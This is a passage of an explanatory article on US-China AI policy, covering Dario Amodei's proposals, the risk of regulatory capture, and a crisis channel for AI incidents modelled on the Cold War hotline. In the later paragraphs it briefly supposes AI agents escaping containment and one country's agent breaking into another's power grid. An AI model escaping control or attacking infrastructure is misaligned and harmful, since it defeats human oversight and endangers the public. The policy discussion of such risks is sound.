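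Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, is a real danger here, though it is more likely for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. Denying chips to Chinese labs directly weakens companies that give away competing models. A mandatory wait before using new models would hurt Anthropic at least as much as its American rivals, because it relies heavily on its own models for research. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection would not normally ask for either. Congress could adopt the waiting period and leave chip policy to people with less to gain from it.

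### Cooperating on safety without slowing down

The two governments could cooperate on many dangers without either slowing down. Amodei told CBS that, at a minimum, they should agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. George Chen, of the Asia Group, expected the September talks to explore ways to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure, which neither country wants. The governments could also share methods for testing models and warn each other when an AI agent escapes.

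Bessent takes roughly this position. He wants American labs to keep their technological lead and thinks competition need not affect an agreement to keep humans in charge of military operations. In his November essay, Amodei also welcomed the incident channel but repeated that pausing AI altogether is "infeasible and undesirable".

The case for starting here is that it requires little trust, and neither side would first have to decide who is ahead. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles. Shared tests and incident reports would also help build the measuring tools that the July signatories said were missing.

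Its weakness is that it does not slow AI research, and the pace of that research was what most worried Amodei and the July signatories. A warning about an escaped model helps only if people can still contain the model. AI may also advance too quickly for the two countries to wait nine years between a hotline and a treaty.

A communication channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government would have to persuade the other quickly that this was an accident and not an attack. This would be easier if the two governments had already agreed on what to report and to whom. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
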